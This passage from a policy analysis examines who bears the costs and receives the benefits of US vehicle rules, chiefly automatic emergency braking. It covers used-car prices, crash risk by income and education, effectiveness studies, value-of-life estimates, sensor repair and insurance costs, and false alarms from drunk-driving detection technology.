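Davis and Knittel assumed the effect on a model's price fades as its cars are scrapped, because they did not observe how the standards changed used prices. About 22% of cars are gone after ten years, so a ten-year-old car keeps 78% of the original tax or subsidy. On that assumption, a $500 rise in the price of a new car would add $390 to the price of a ten-year-old one, about four times as much as in the earlier example. They call this a strong assumption. Elsewhere in the paper, they list burdens that vary much less with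 income, from 0.111% of income in the poorest tenth to 0.108% in the richest, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

They also assumed that buyers bear the whole tax and that nobody changes cars because of it. If poorer buyers are more likely to be put off by a higher price, carmakers may absorb more of the tax on the models those buyers choose, and keep more of the subsidy. The calculation also leaves out what owners of efficient cars save on fuel.

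### Charging by the car or by the gallon

Levinson (2019), in *Energy Efficiency Standards Are More Regressive Than Energy Taxes*, argues that fuel-economy standards are harder on the poor than gasoline taxes when both raise the same amount of money. A gasoline tax charges people for how much they drive, while a standard works more like a charge on each car. Politicians often prefer standards because they think the taxes are harder on the poor.

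In the figures Davis and Knittel report behind an earlier version of the argument, high-income households had three times as many vehicles as low-income ones, with about the same fuel economy, but spent five times as much on gasoline. If one household of each kind together had to pay $600, the poorer one would pay $100 under a gasoline tax and $150 under a charge per vehicle. The comparison would change if richer people drove cars that used much more fuel per mile, because a standard would then cost them more per car.

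Davis and Knittel conclude that the standards are less regressive than a carbon tax whose revenue the government keeps, but more regressive than one whose revenue it returns in equal payments to everyone. Their ranking differs from Levinson's partly because Levinson adjusted the policies to raise equal sums and they did not. Standards and safety mandates both raise almost no revenue that a government could return.

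Levinson's reasoning applies to automatic braking. The equipment costs the same whether its owner drives 3,000 miles a year or 20,000, but someone who drives more has more chances to need it.

### Whether fuel savings repay poorer drivers

Greene and Welch (2017) and the National Research Council (2015), which advises the US government on science, produced the two studies in which low-income motorists benefited overall because of fuel savings.

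Suppose the $500 feature saves fuel instead of preventing crashes, and is worth $40 a year to someone driving an old car. In the depreciation table, an owner who has the car from its tenth year to its fifteenth bears $46 of the equipment's cost. That owner would save $200 on fuel. The car's first owner bears $273 and would need to save about $55 a year to break even.

Conrad and Graham criticise both studies for their thin analysis of used-car prices. This is a serious gap because the example only works if the fuel-saving equipment loses value as fast as the car. If buyers of old cars will pay more for lower fuel bills, sellers can add most of the expected savings to the price.

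Jacobsen and van Benthem's data suggest that used-car buyers pay for fuel savings. Among vehicles at least ten years old, a $1 rise in the price of gasoline increased the value of the most efficient quarter by $790 relative to the least efficient quarter. At 8,000 miles a year, the efficient vehicles use about 220 fewer gallons, so buyers were paying for roughly three and a half years of savings. But a standard also increases the supply of efficient used cars, which should reduce the premium sellers can charge. Whether poor drivers benefit overall depends on which effect is larger, and neither study settled that.

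Conrad and Graham add that neither study examined the later size-based targets.

### What carries over to a braking rule

Safety rules should produce the same delay that Jacobsen found, in which new-car buyers pay first and the cost reaches poorer households over the following decade. As in Jacobsen's results, the final burden will probably also fall more heavily on poorer households, because a similar cost on every car takes a larger share of a poor owner's income.

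The amounts would probably differ between fuel-economy standards and a braking rule. Under fuel-economy standards, a poor household can avoid the hidden tax by choosing a subsidised model such as a Civic. A braking rule subsidises no model, so households can't avoid its cost this way. It also doesn't create a shortage of large vehicles, which caused much of the loss in Jacobsen's simulation.

A driver sees the savings from an efficient car at every fill-up but may never notice the crashes that better braking prevents, and some of the people it protects are pedestrians and other motorists. Used-car buyers may therefore pay little extra for better braking, particularly if they have little money to spend on safety. New-car buyers would then recover less of its cost when they sell. This holds only while used cars without the feature are still available, because once nearly every used car has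 it, buyers can't save money by refusing it.

The US braking rule's effect on the used-car market depends mostly on how much it adds to the cost of a new car. NHTSA estimates $23 per new vehicle, which would add less than $5 to the price of a used car if used prices rise by a fifth as much as new ones. If every new vehicle needed $4,200 of changes, the top of the industry's disputed range, the average used car would cost about $860 more, and owners would scrap about a tenth fewer ten-year-old cars.

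### The 2026 reset of fuel-economy standards

The US government, by contrast, has now loosened fuel economy standards. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), a final rule signed on 25 September, changes the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Regulators had projected that new vehicles would average 50.4 miles per gallon in model year 2031, but they now expect only 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

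The Transportation Department claims that cutting mileage rules will take $1,300 off the average cost of a new vehicle, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) gives the government's estimate of total savings as $138 billion over five years. At 16 million new vehicles a year, saving $1,300 on each would total only $104 billion over five years, so the government's estimate must be based on a different count of vehicles or include other savings.

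Drivers will spend some of that money on extra fuel. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 34.9 miles per gallon uses about 106 gallons more than one that gets 50.4. At $3 a gallon, that is nearly $320 a year, which would use up the $1,300 in about four years. Later owners would still have the higher fuel bills, though they should also pay less for the car. The comparison assumes that carmakers would have reached 50.4, which is doubtful because Congress cut the fines for missing the standards to zero in 2025.

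The US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* also says the rule will enhance safety. The rule could do so by reversing the Gruenspecht effect, since cheaper new cars should lead owners to scrap old ones sooner. The effect would be small. If new cars became $1,300 cheaper and used cars about $265 cheaper, the share of $5,000 cars that owners scrap each year would rise from about 4.0% to 4.1%.

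The reset could still provide evidence on used prices that researchers have lacked. If Davis and Knittel are right, the hidden taxes and subsidies should shrink, so models that missed their old targets should become cheaper relative to those that beat them. Researchers could check whether used prices for the same models follow, how quickly, and up to what age of car. Tariffs and interest rates affect most models at once, so they would distort this comparison less than they distort average prices. Gasoline prices would be a bigger problem because they also change the relative value of efficient and inefficient cars.

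A braking rule raises the price of all new cars at once, so predicting its effect requires knowing how much used-car prices overall change when new-car prices do. That will be harder to learn from the reset, because the end of fines in 2025 may already have changed what carmakers charge, and the federal tax credits for electric cars ended the same year.

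## Who gets the added safety, and how soon

Conrad and Graham split the benefit of a safety rule into three terms. For any income group:

average benefit = baseline risk × effectiveness × willingness to pay

Baseline risk is the chance of harm without the rule, and effectiveness is the share of that risk the rule removes. Willingness to pay is how much money people would pay to remove a given amount of risk. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, a feature removes a tenth of that risk, and the driver would pay at a rate of $10 million per expected death prevented. The feature is worth $100 a year to that driver. For someone with twice the risk and half the willingness to pay, the calculated benefit is also $100, although the feature is twice as likely to save their life.

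### Crash risk by education and income

Because US crash databases don't record income, researchers mostly use education, which death certificates record. *Race, Hispanic origin, and socioeconomic status* (Braver, 2003) compared deaths in 1995 among vehicle occupants aged 25 to 64 with survey data on how many trips people made. Per trip, men who had not finished high school were 3.52 times as likely to die as men with at least some college. For women the ratio was 2.79. The gap appeared in cities, suburbs, small towns and the countryside.

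Poorer households also make fewer trips. In 2009, households with incomes below $10,000 made 2,100 trips by motor vehicle, compared with 4,815 for those above $80,000. If people without a high-school diploma travelled that much less, their annual risk would be only about 1.5 times as high for men and 1.2 times for women. That adjustment is probably too big, because poor households tend to have fewer members, so the difference in trips per person is smaller.

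Newer studies count deaths per person, which automatically accounts for the number of trips. In a study by Sam Harper and colleagues (described in The Verge Today, 2015), the least educated Americans died in crashes at 2.4 times the rate of the most educated in 1995 and 4.3 times in 2010. Deaths fell most among the more educated and may have risen among the least educated, according to Road Safety GB's *US study reveals road death inequalities* (2015).

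Some of this widening may have occurred because fewer Americans now leave school early, and those who do are probably further behind everyone else than they were in 1995. But the gap is also large between broader education groups. *Understanding the Link between Education and Traffic Safety* (Grant and Cox, 2016) cites a calculation that white Americans aged 45 to 54 with at most a high-school degree died in transport accidents at four times the rate of college graduates. The evidence for women is less consistent. A 2020 review, *Association of Social Determinants of Health and Road Traffic Deaths*, includes a long-running US study that found roughly double the risk among less educated men but no such pattern among women.

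Evidence on income itself is weaker. In a 2022 study for NHTSA, *Evaluating Disparities in Traffic Fatalities by Race, Ethnicity, and Income*, Glassbrenner, Herbert and colleagues compared average incomes and traffic death rates across counties. Richer counties had clearly lower death rates in only eight states. This is only weak evidence about individuals, because the analysis counts deaths in the county where the crash happened, and a highway crash in a rich county can kill someone who lives in a poor one.

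The same analysis found that Black Americans died at a rate of 1.70 per 100 million miles travelled, compared with 1.04 for white Americans. According to Massenkoff, the two groups' death rates per person had been similar since at least the early 1970s but have diverged since 2014.

A high overall risk doesn't guarantee a large benefit from any one feature. Automatic braking mostly prevents a car from hitting something ahead of it. If poorer drivers die more often because they drive on worse roads, don't wear seat belts or wait longer for an ambulance, better braking will remove a smaller share of their extra risk. The right baseline for a braking rule is the risk of the crashes that braking can prevent, but these studies measure only total risk.

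### How much driver assistance reduces crashes

Comparing cars with and without driver assistance could be misleading, because careful drivers may be more likely to buy it. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) addressed this by comparing versions of the same model, since carmakers often add new equipment to the expensive versions first. The top version of the Acura MDX, an SUV, got driver assistance in model year 2015. The middle version got it in 2018, and the cheapest didn't get it during the study. If driver assistance works, the top version's accident record should improve more in 2015 than the records of the other two.

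They made this comparison for every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, using police accident reports and 6,268 combinations of model, version and model year. Vehicles with driver assistance had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents, 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles and about a third fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents. They found almost no effect on fatal accidents involving several vehicles, but the true effect could be anything from 22% fewer to 28% more.

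The method assumes that people who bought the top version of the MDX in 2015 were no more careful than those who bought it in 2014. Data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners mostly support this. Early buyers of driver assistance were slightly more educated and more likely to be married, but their ages and incomes were similar. Because the study counts real accidents, its results already include the effect of any drop in drivers' attention when the car can brake by itself. The study counts a vehicle as having driver assistance even if the system was only an optional extra, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

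The reduction in accidents was about the same for cheap and expensive vehicles. This supports Conrad and Graham's assumption that a feature works equally well for every income group once everyone has it. However, driver assistance was so new in 2018 that the study could not show how well it works in a twelve-year-old car with its third owner.

The Texas study covers a bundle of features, including lane-departure warnings, so it can't show what automatic braking does alone. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) separates them. The study, by a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, covered 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states. The researchers counted how often each group of cars rear-ended another vehicle and how often they were rear-ended. A car's braking system should have little effect on the second number, so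 it serves as a measure of the cars' exposure to traffic.

By this measure, automatic braking prevented 49% of the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, and 42% of those that caused death or serious injury. This is consistent with the much smaller figure from Texas. If a car hits the vehicle ahead in a fifth of its accidents with other vehicles, halving those crashes reduces the total by 10%.

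The studies' results are harder to reconcile for cars that leave the road. PARTS found that lane-keeping systems prevented only about 5% of these crashes, or around 10% of those with at least moderate injuries, and that warnings alone had no clear effect. The estimated one-third reduction in fatal single-vehicle accidents may therefore be too high, since fatal accidents are rare and the estimate is less certain. It is also a poor guide to what a braking mandate would achieve. Maheshri and colleagues think it is premature to conclude that the government should require these systems, partly because they did not compare the benefits with the cost of installation.

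### How long it takes for protection to spread

A safety feature protects only drivers whose cars have it. The average passenger vehicle in the US is 12.8 years old, up about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) forecasts when 95% of registered vehicles will have each feature.

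| Feature | First model year | Requirement for new vehicles | 95% of registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Mandate, 2011 | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | Mandate, 2018 | 2040 |
| Automatic braking | 2006 | Voluntary promise, 2022 | 2045 |
| Automatic braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | None in the forecast | 2046 |
| Blind-spot monitoring | 2007 | None | 2045 |
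| Headlights that turn with the steering | 2004 | None | After 2050 |

The wait has tended to grow as cars last longer. Automotive Fleet reported an earlier forecast by the institute that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles. The 2024 forecast implies 39 years.

A mandate doesn't make owners replace their cars any faster. Both mandated features in the table are forecast to reach 95% of vehicles 22 or 23 years after their mandates took effect. Automatic braking is forecast to reach that level 23 years after the deadline for carmakers' voluntary promise, so a promise that nearly every carmaker keeps spreads a feature about as quickly as a law does.

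Blind-spot monitoring has had neither a mandate nor an industry-wide promise, yet its forecast date is the same as for automatic braking. That doesn't establish that mandates hardly matter, because the forecast extends past growth and assumes that carmakers will keep adding the feature until almost every model has it. Carmakers sometimes stop, as they did with turning headlights. The share of models with these as standard fell after 2015 and was still only 15% in 2023.

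A mandate can bring a feature to the last few models without it and to buyers who would have declined it. In 2023, automatic braking was standard on 78% of new models, optional on 10% and unavailable on the rest. When a car's first buyer declines an optional feature to save money, later owners go without it too, so a mandate also gives used-car buyers a protection they could not have ordered themselves.

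The US braking rule would also raise the quality of braking systems, which these forecasts don't measure.

Suppose two households each replace their car every five years, one with a new car and the other with a ten-year-old car. If every new car has automatic braking from 2022, the first household gets it by 2027 at the latest. The second is certain to get it only with its first purchase after 2032, which could be as late as 2037. For systems that meet the stricter 2029 standard, the dates are 2034 for the first household and 2039 to 2044 for the second. Postponing the rule by two years would delay all of these dates by two years.

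Some used-car buyers will get the feature earlier because many cars had it before it became universal. Others will get it later because they keep their cars for more than five years, and a rule that raises new-car prices also slightly delays scrapping. In a standard economic analysis with a discount rate of 3% a year, safety that arrives ten years later counts for about a quarter less.

The gap between the two households may never close. PARTS found that automatic braking prevented about 46% of the relevant crashes in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Newer and fuller bundles of features on Mazdas also gave better protection, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). As long as a feature keeps improving, people who buy ten-year-old cars will get a less effective version than people who can afford new ones.

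### Protection for people who don't buy the feature

A required feature also protects people outside the car. When a car with automatic braking stops in time, the people in the car ahead avoid a crash too, however old their own car is. The National Safety Council cites a forecast that 55% of registered vehicles will have automatic braking by 2029, so a household that buys ten-year-old cars may benefit from other drivers' automatic braking before it has its own.

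Maheshri and colleagues think such benefits to others are modest, because the only deaths they found driver assistance to prevent were in single-vehicle accidents. I put less weight on this than on the PARTS result, because their estimate for multi-vehicle deaths is also consistent with a large reduction, and fewer than a fifth of the vehicles in their data had the technology.

Pedestrians make up about a fifth of US traffic deaths. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) puts all traffic deaths at 36,640 in 2025, and pedestrian deaths at more than 7,000 in a typical year. Poor people without cars, who walk a lot, stand to benefit from braking systems that detect pedestrians.

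So far these systems have been much less effective for pedestrians than for cars. PARTS found that they prevented 8.5% of injury crashes in which the front of a car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. The estimate for deaths and serious injuries was 10%, but there were too few cases to rule out no effect. IIHS gave a higher figure, 27%, in slides for the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

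Darkness is a large part of the problem. Glassbrenner and colleagues report that 73% of pedestrian deaths in 2018 happened between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Axios notes that IIHS found in 2022 that automatic braking worked less well at night. Tests by AAA, the motoring organisation, showed improvement by 2025, though results still varied a lot between models. The federal rule requires braking for pedestrians in the dark, so it could improve most on carmakers' voluntary efforts at night.

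Pedestrians benefit as more cars can brake for them automatically, even if their own household doesn't buy a newer car. About 21% of registered vehicles could do this in 2023, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. The benefit will come later in places where most cars on the road are older, which probably includes many poor neighbourhoods.

### What poorer people would pay for safety

Economists usually put a money value on safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million. The VSL doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

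How much less people with lower incomes would pay depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it changes when income changes by 1%. Conrad and Graham cite a literature survey by Viscusi and Masterman (2017) that found an average of 0.5 to 0.7 in the US. In Conrad and Graham's example, which uses an elasticity of 0.6, the VSL is $10 million at an income of $50,000, $7 million at $25,000 and $5.4 million at $10,000. A constant elasticity of 0.6 implies lower values for the two lower incomes, $6.6 million and $3.8 million.

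Even $3.8 million may be too high. It means that someone living on $10,000 a year would spend $380 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. People who can barely afford food and rent have almost nothing left for safety, so the elasticity probably rises as income falls. Viscusi and Masterman suggest the elasticity could be as high as 2.0 for the lowest-paid workers. Kniesner and colleagues (2010) found that the VSL of the highest-income workers was nine times that of the lowest-income workers.

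The table shows how much this matters. The steeper case uses an elasticity of 0.6 for incomes down to $25,000 and 2.0 below that. The risk columns give the risk a person must face, as a multiple of the risk faced by someone with an income of $50,000, for the same feature to be worth as many dollars to both.

| Income | VSL, elasticity 0.6 | Risk needed | VSL, steeper case | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
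| $50,000 | $10 million | 1.0 | $10 million | 1.0 |
| $25,000 | $6.6 million | 1.5 | $6.6 million | 1.5 |
| $10,000 | $3.8 million | 2.6 | $1.1 million | 9.5 |

The least educated Americans died in crashes at 2.4 to 4.3 times the rate of the most educated. If the differences by income are similar, poor people's extra risk could outweigh their lower willingness to pay in the first case but not in the second. Conrad and Graham conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the monetary benefits of safety standards are larger or smaller for low-income households. Most evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from workers' wages in dangerous jobs, which may be a poor guide for retired, disabled or unemployed people.

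### Whether to value lives by what people can pay

US agencies generally use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. Many people find any alternative offensive, because a lower value for poor people would seem to mean that their lives matter less. Poor people are willing to pay less for safety because they have less money, not because they care less about staying alive.

The best argument for using lower values applies to rules paid for by the people they protect. Suppose a rule costs each driver $60 a year and reduces their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. With a uniform VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $100 and the rule passes a cost-benefit test. A driver with a VSL of $3.8 million values the same protection at $38, so the rule leaves that driver $22 worse off by their own judgement. Sunstein (2004), in *Valuing Life*, argued for this reason that a uniform value can hurt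 the poor by forcing them to buy more safety than they want. Giving extra weight to poor people's dollars doesn't solve this, because it raises the $60 cost and the $38 benefit by the same proportion.

The argument for a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) for poor people fails when somebody else pays for their safety. Poor pedestrians gain from better braking at no cost to them, whatever VSL the agency uses. But if the agency used a lower VSL for them, it might decide that detecting them was not worth the money, and they would lose the protection and get nothing in return. A uniform VSL is easier to defend here. Because the braking rule makes poor drivers pay something and protects poor pedestrians for free, no single VSL is right for all of its effects.

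Buyers' own judgements may also be wrong, since they can't easily tell how well a car brakes in an emergency. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring the value of safety from what people pay for it, especially in a used car.

### Whether the cost of a rule can itself harm health

Richer people live longer on average, so a rule that makes people poorer might cause some deaths while preventing others. Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) estimated that one additional death occurs for about every $15 million of lost income, or roughly $24 million in 2020 dollars. They concluded that a rule that costs more than this per life saved probably causes more deaths than it prevents.

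If automatic braking costs $354 million a year, as NHTSA estimates, that expense would lead to about 15 deaths by this calculation, compared with at least 362 that the agency expects the rule to prevent. At $500 per vehicle, the expense would lead to about 320 deaths, which would cancel most of the benefit. The argument therefore matters only if the carmakers' cost estimates are closer to the truth than NHTSA's.

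The link between income and deaths is also uncertain. Illness reduces earnings, and education affects both income and health, so part of the correlation does not come from money. Cesarini and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by studying Swedish lottery players, whose winnings were random, and found no clear effect of wealth on adult mortality. But Sweden has generous public health care and benefits, and losing $500 could do more harm to an American household already behind on rent.

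Even if the effect is real, an analyst who measures benefits by willingness to pay should not add these deaths to the cost of a rule. The amount people would pay for safety already reflects other uses of the money, including food and medicine, so adding the deaths would count the same loss twice.

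## Costs after purchase: repairs, insurance, false alarms and lost support

Automatic braking continues to cost money after the sale because stones and minor collisions break its sensors. Many cars have a camera behind the windshield and a radar unit behind the front bumper or grille. The braking software uses these sensors to locate other vehicles, so it makes mistakes if one points slightly the wrong way. According to S&P Global, a business data company, turning the camera by one degree moves its aim by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is nearly half the width of an American traffic lane.

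A mechanic who replaces the windshield has to calibrate the camera. Some sensors need special equipment in the workshop, some need a drive under set conditions, and many need both. Taking off a bumper to reach the radiator also means calibrating the sensors behind the bumper. Even a wheel alignment can require calibration, because the car uses the steering wheel's angle to estimate where it is heading.

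### What the sensors add to a repair bill

AAA's *Cost of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Repairs* (2023) gives prices for four common repairs, averaged over a Ford F-150, a Nissan Rogue and a Toyota Camry. Professional insurance estimators in California and Michigan estimated these prices for hypothetical damage.

| Repair | Total bill | Cost of driver-assistance parts and labour | Share |
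|---|---|---|---|
| Minor front collision | $11,708 | $1,541 | 13% |
| Minor rear collision | $1,698 | $685 | 40% |
| Side mirror | $1,508 | $1,067 | 71% |
| Windshield | $1,440 | $360 | 25% |

AAA reports that driver assistance accounts for 37.6% of repair costs. This figure averages the percentages for four types of repair, so a broken mirror has the same weight as a front collision, which costs nearly eight times as much to repair. Driver assistance accounts for 22% of the combined cost of the four repairs.

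Little of this cost comes from the US braking rule, which NHTSA estimates will add a radar unit to only 5% of vehicles. The unit adds a little over $90 to a car's price, but replacing a front radar costs $500 to $1,300, according to AAA's *Fixing Advanced Vehicle Systems Makes Up Over One-Third of Repair Costs*. If 3% of these cars damaged their radar each year and the average repair cost $900, repairs would average $27 per car a year, or $405 over 15 years, more than four times the radar's original cost. Averaged over all new vehicles, that would be about $20 per vehicle, almost as much as NHTSA's $23 estimate for the whole rule.

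### Broken sensors in old cars

The $405 figure holds only if owners pay for every repair, and many probably don't. A $900 repair is more than a fifth of the value of a typical 15-year-old car, even with Jacobsen and van Benthem's prices adjusted for inflation. The car also drives normally without automatic braking, so an owner who is short of money has a strong incentive to ignore the warning light.

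There don't seem to be good data on how many owners do this. The closest evidence is *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American owners who did have their front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or cameras repaired. Among those who had a feature calibrated after a crash or windshield damage, about half said it still had problems afterwards. Problems were more common after repairs by independent garages than by dealers, although both calibrated the features at similar rates.

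The survey relies on owners' memories, and calibration may be more common after serious damage. Still, it suggests paying for a repair doesn't always restore the protection. That matters most to people with older cars, who tend to use independent garages because the warranty has expired and dealers charge more.

A bill in Congress would help those garages. It includes calibration standards and some rights to access repair information. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Wilson (2026) reported in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that the committee's text was due to go into a larger transportation bill, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-September.

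Governments could also check for broken sensors at routine inspections, as the European Commission proposed in 2025. This would protect other road users, but poor owners who can now put off the repair would have to pay for it to keep driving.

### Whether insurance gets cheaper

Insurers pay more for each repair when a car has driver assistance, but they pay for fewer crashes. They pay for damage to the policyholder's own car under collision cover, and for damage the policyholder does to other people's cars and property under property damage liability cover.

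Moore (2026), in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs*, reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared otherwise identical cars from model years 2017 to 2022 with and without a bundle of driver-assistance features. Collision claims for cars with the features were about 10% more expensive but about 10% less frequent. Insurers' overall losses on these claims were about 5% lower, although the rounded figures imply a fall of only 1%. Liability claims were 15% more expensive but almost 40% less frequent, so losses fell by almost 30%.

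Sensors don't explain all of the increase in cost per claim, because liability cover pays for the other driver's car, which is no more likely to have sensors than any other car. Moore's explanation is that driver assistance mostly prevents cheap, low-speed crashes, so the average cost of the remaining ones goes up.

Early systems saved insurers much less. The table shows results from HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), which compares Mazdas with and without each bundle.

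| Features | Model years | Change in collision losses | Change in liability losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking and collision warning | 2015–18 | About 0 | −10% |
| The above, adaptive cruise control, lane warnings and automatic high beams | 2015–18 | +2% (not significant) | −14% |
| The above and steering that keeps the car in its lane | 2016–18 | −3% | −21% |
| The above and newer braking that detects pedestrians | 2018–23 | −14% (not significant) | −33% |

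The 14% fall is uncertain because few recent Mazdas lack these features and can serve as a comparison. The three early bundles were also associated with more of the most expensive collision claims. HLDI attributes this to early systems that did little to prevent high-speed crashes and added equipment to replace when one happened. Those cars are now roughly 8 to 11 years old, so many belong to the used-car buyers who can least afford a large bill.

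None of this shows that premiums fell. In 2016, when automatic braking cost more than $2,000 on most vehicles, the Associated Press reported that the insurance discount for it was likely to be zero (Krisher, 2016). The Press Herald's version of the story said that only two of the 11 biggest US car insurers gave discounts for the new technology. British insurers were quicker. Before 2014, the magazine What Car? reported that they would take automatic braking into account when rating car models, which could cut premiums by 7–10%. More recently, experts told United Policyholders, an American consumer group, that automatic braking might earn a discount but that many other features probably wouldn't.

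Insurers may be passing on the savings even when they offer no discount for the feature. They also base premiums on each model's claims history, so a model that crashes less can become cheaper to insure without a specific discount for its brakes. Once every new car has the feature, insurers have no reason to offer a separate discount for it. Comparing premiums for similar drivers in equipped and unequipped versions of the same car would be a better test, but HLDI's published results cover claims, not premiums. The rise in average premiums since 2020 is weak evidence either way, because repair prices rose by more than 40% over the same period for many reasons besides sensors.

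### What a first owner and a third owner pay

Suppose a car has the $500 feature from the earlier depreciation example. The car's first owner sells it after five years, and its third owner has it from its tenth year to its fifteenth. Without the feature, an insurer would expect to pay $400 a year in collision claims and $200 a year in liability claims for each owner.

The first owner has both kinds of cover. The third owner has only liability cover, which nearly every state requires, and pays for damage to the old car out of pocket. In this example, the third owner has a 5% chance each year of a crash that does $2,400 of ordinary damage, and a 3% chance of needing a $900 sensor repair. The "current" system performs like the cars in Moore's comparison, and the "early" one performs like the most basic Mazda bundle. Negative numbers are savings.

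| Over five years | First owner, current system | Third owner, current system | Third owner, early system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the feature loses | $273 | $46 | $46 |
| Sensor repairs | Insurer pays | $135 | $135 |
| Uninsured crash damage avoided | – | −$60 | −$18 |
| Lower insurance claims | −$400 | −$300 | −$100 |
| Net cost if premiums fall as much as claims | −$127 | −$179 | $63 |
| Net cost if premiums don't fall | $273 | $121 | $163 |

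Whether the feature pays for itself depends mostly on whether insurers pass on the savings. The third owner can do better than the first, because driver assistance saves the most on liability cover. But a third owner in 2026 is much more likely to have an early system, which loses them money whether or not insurers pass on the savings. The $135 for sensors is an average. Most third owners will pay nothing, but about one in seven will have to pay $900 or drive without the protection.

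These sums leave out injuries, which could easily matter more than everything in the table.

### A car that checks whether its driver is drunk

A car usually still works after its automatic braking system fails, but a failure in technology that detects impaired drivers may leave the owner unable to drive normally. In Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver, without the driver having to do anything such as blow into a tube, and then prevents or limits driving.

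The rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but has gone no further. In its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, the agency said detection around the legal alcohol limit still had an "unacceptably high" error rate. It knew of no car in production that could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit.

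In January the House voted 268 to 164 to reject a bid to block funding for the requirement to put anti-drunk-driving technology in new vehicles, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. In April, Roy's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* proposed repealing the requirement. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny funding for the rule and let the Transportation Department study the technology instead, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026). NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October, according to Fix's (2026) *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, so carmakers don't yet have to install anything.

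The law doesn't give the government or the police any power to shut down a car remotely, although opponents call the technology a "kill switch". The car itself would make the decision. MADD argues that suitable technology already exists and wouldn't disturb sober drivers. NHTSA's position is more convincing, because reviews it published in 2024 found nothing on sale that was both passive and accurate.

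The potential benefit is enormous. Crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US traffic deaths, and MADD cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. The trouble is that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and almost all of those drivers are sober:

sober trips interrupted per day = sober trips per day × false-positive rate

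The false-positive rate is the share of sober trips on which the car wrongly classifies the driver as impaired. The table assumes 240 million drivers and that every car has the technology. The last column is the value of saving 10,000 lives, at NHTSA's figure of $14.1 million per death, divided by the number of false alarms in a year.

| False-positive rate | Sober trips interrupted per day | False alarms per driver | Average cost per false alarm that would cancel the benefit |
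|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 million | 9 or 10 a year | $62 |
| 0.1% | 620,000 | About 1 a year | $620 |
| 0.01% | 62,000 | About 1 in ten years | $6,200 |

NHTSA says a drunk-driving detection system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That looks too low, since 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, so even if the system caught nearly all of them, about 64% of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

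An error rate of 0.1% might still be worth accepting, because a false alarm would have to cause $620 of harm on average to outweigh the lives saved. At 1%, the case is much weaker because that threshold falls to $62, which is less than many people earn in half a shift. Both comparisons leave out the price of the equipment and assume that drunk drivers don't find ways around it.

### Who is hurt most by a car that won't start

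False alarms could be regressive even if the technology made the same number of mistakes for everyone. If a false alarm stops a car from starting, someone who works from home may lose ten minutes, and a household with two cars can try the other one. A warehouse worker with one car and no bus service could lose a day's pay, and could be fired after several absences.

Mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people, which an overall accuracy target wouldn't show. If 1% of drivers accounted for every error in a system with a 0.1% false-positive rate, their cars would wrongly stop them on a tenth of their trips, or nearly twice a week.

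There is reason to worry that the sensors are less accurate for some people because of their skin tone, age or disability, but there is little direct evidence. One sensor under development measures alcohol by shining infrared light into a fingertip. In a study by Sjoding and colleagues (2020), pulse oximeters, which use light to measure blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The alcohol sensor may not have this problem, because it uses longer wavelengths, which skin pigment absorbs much less.

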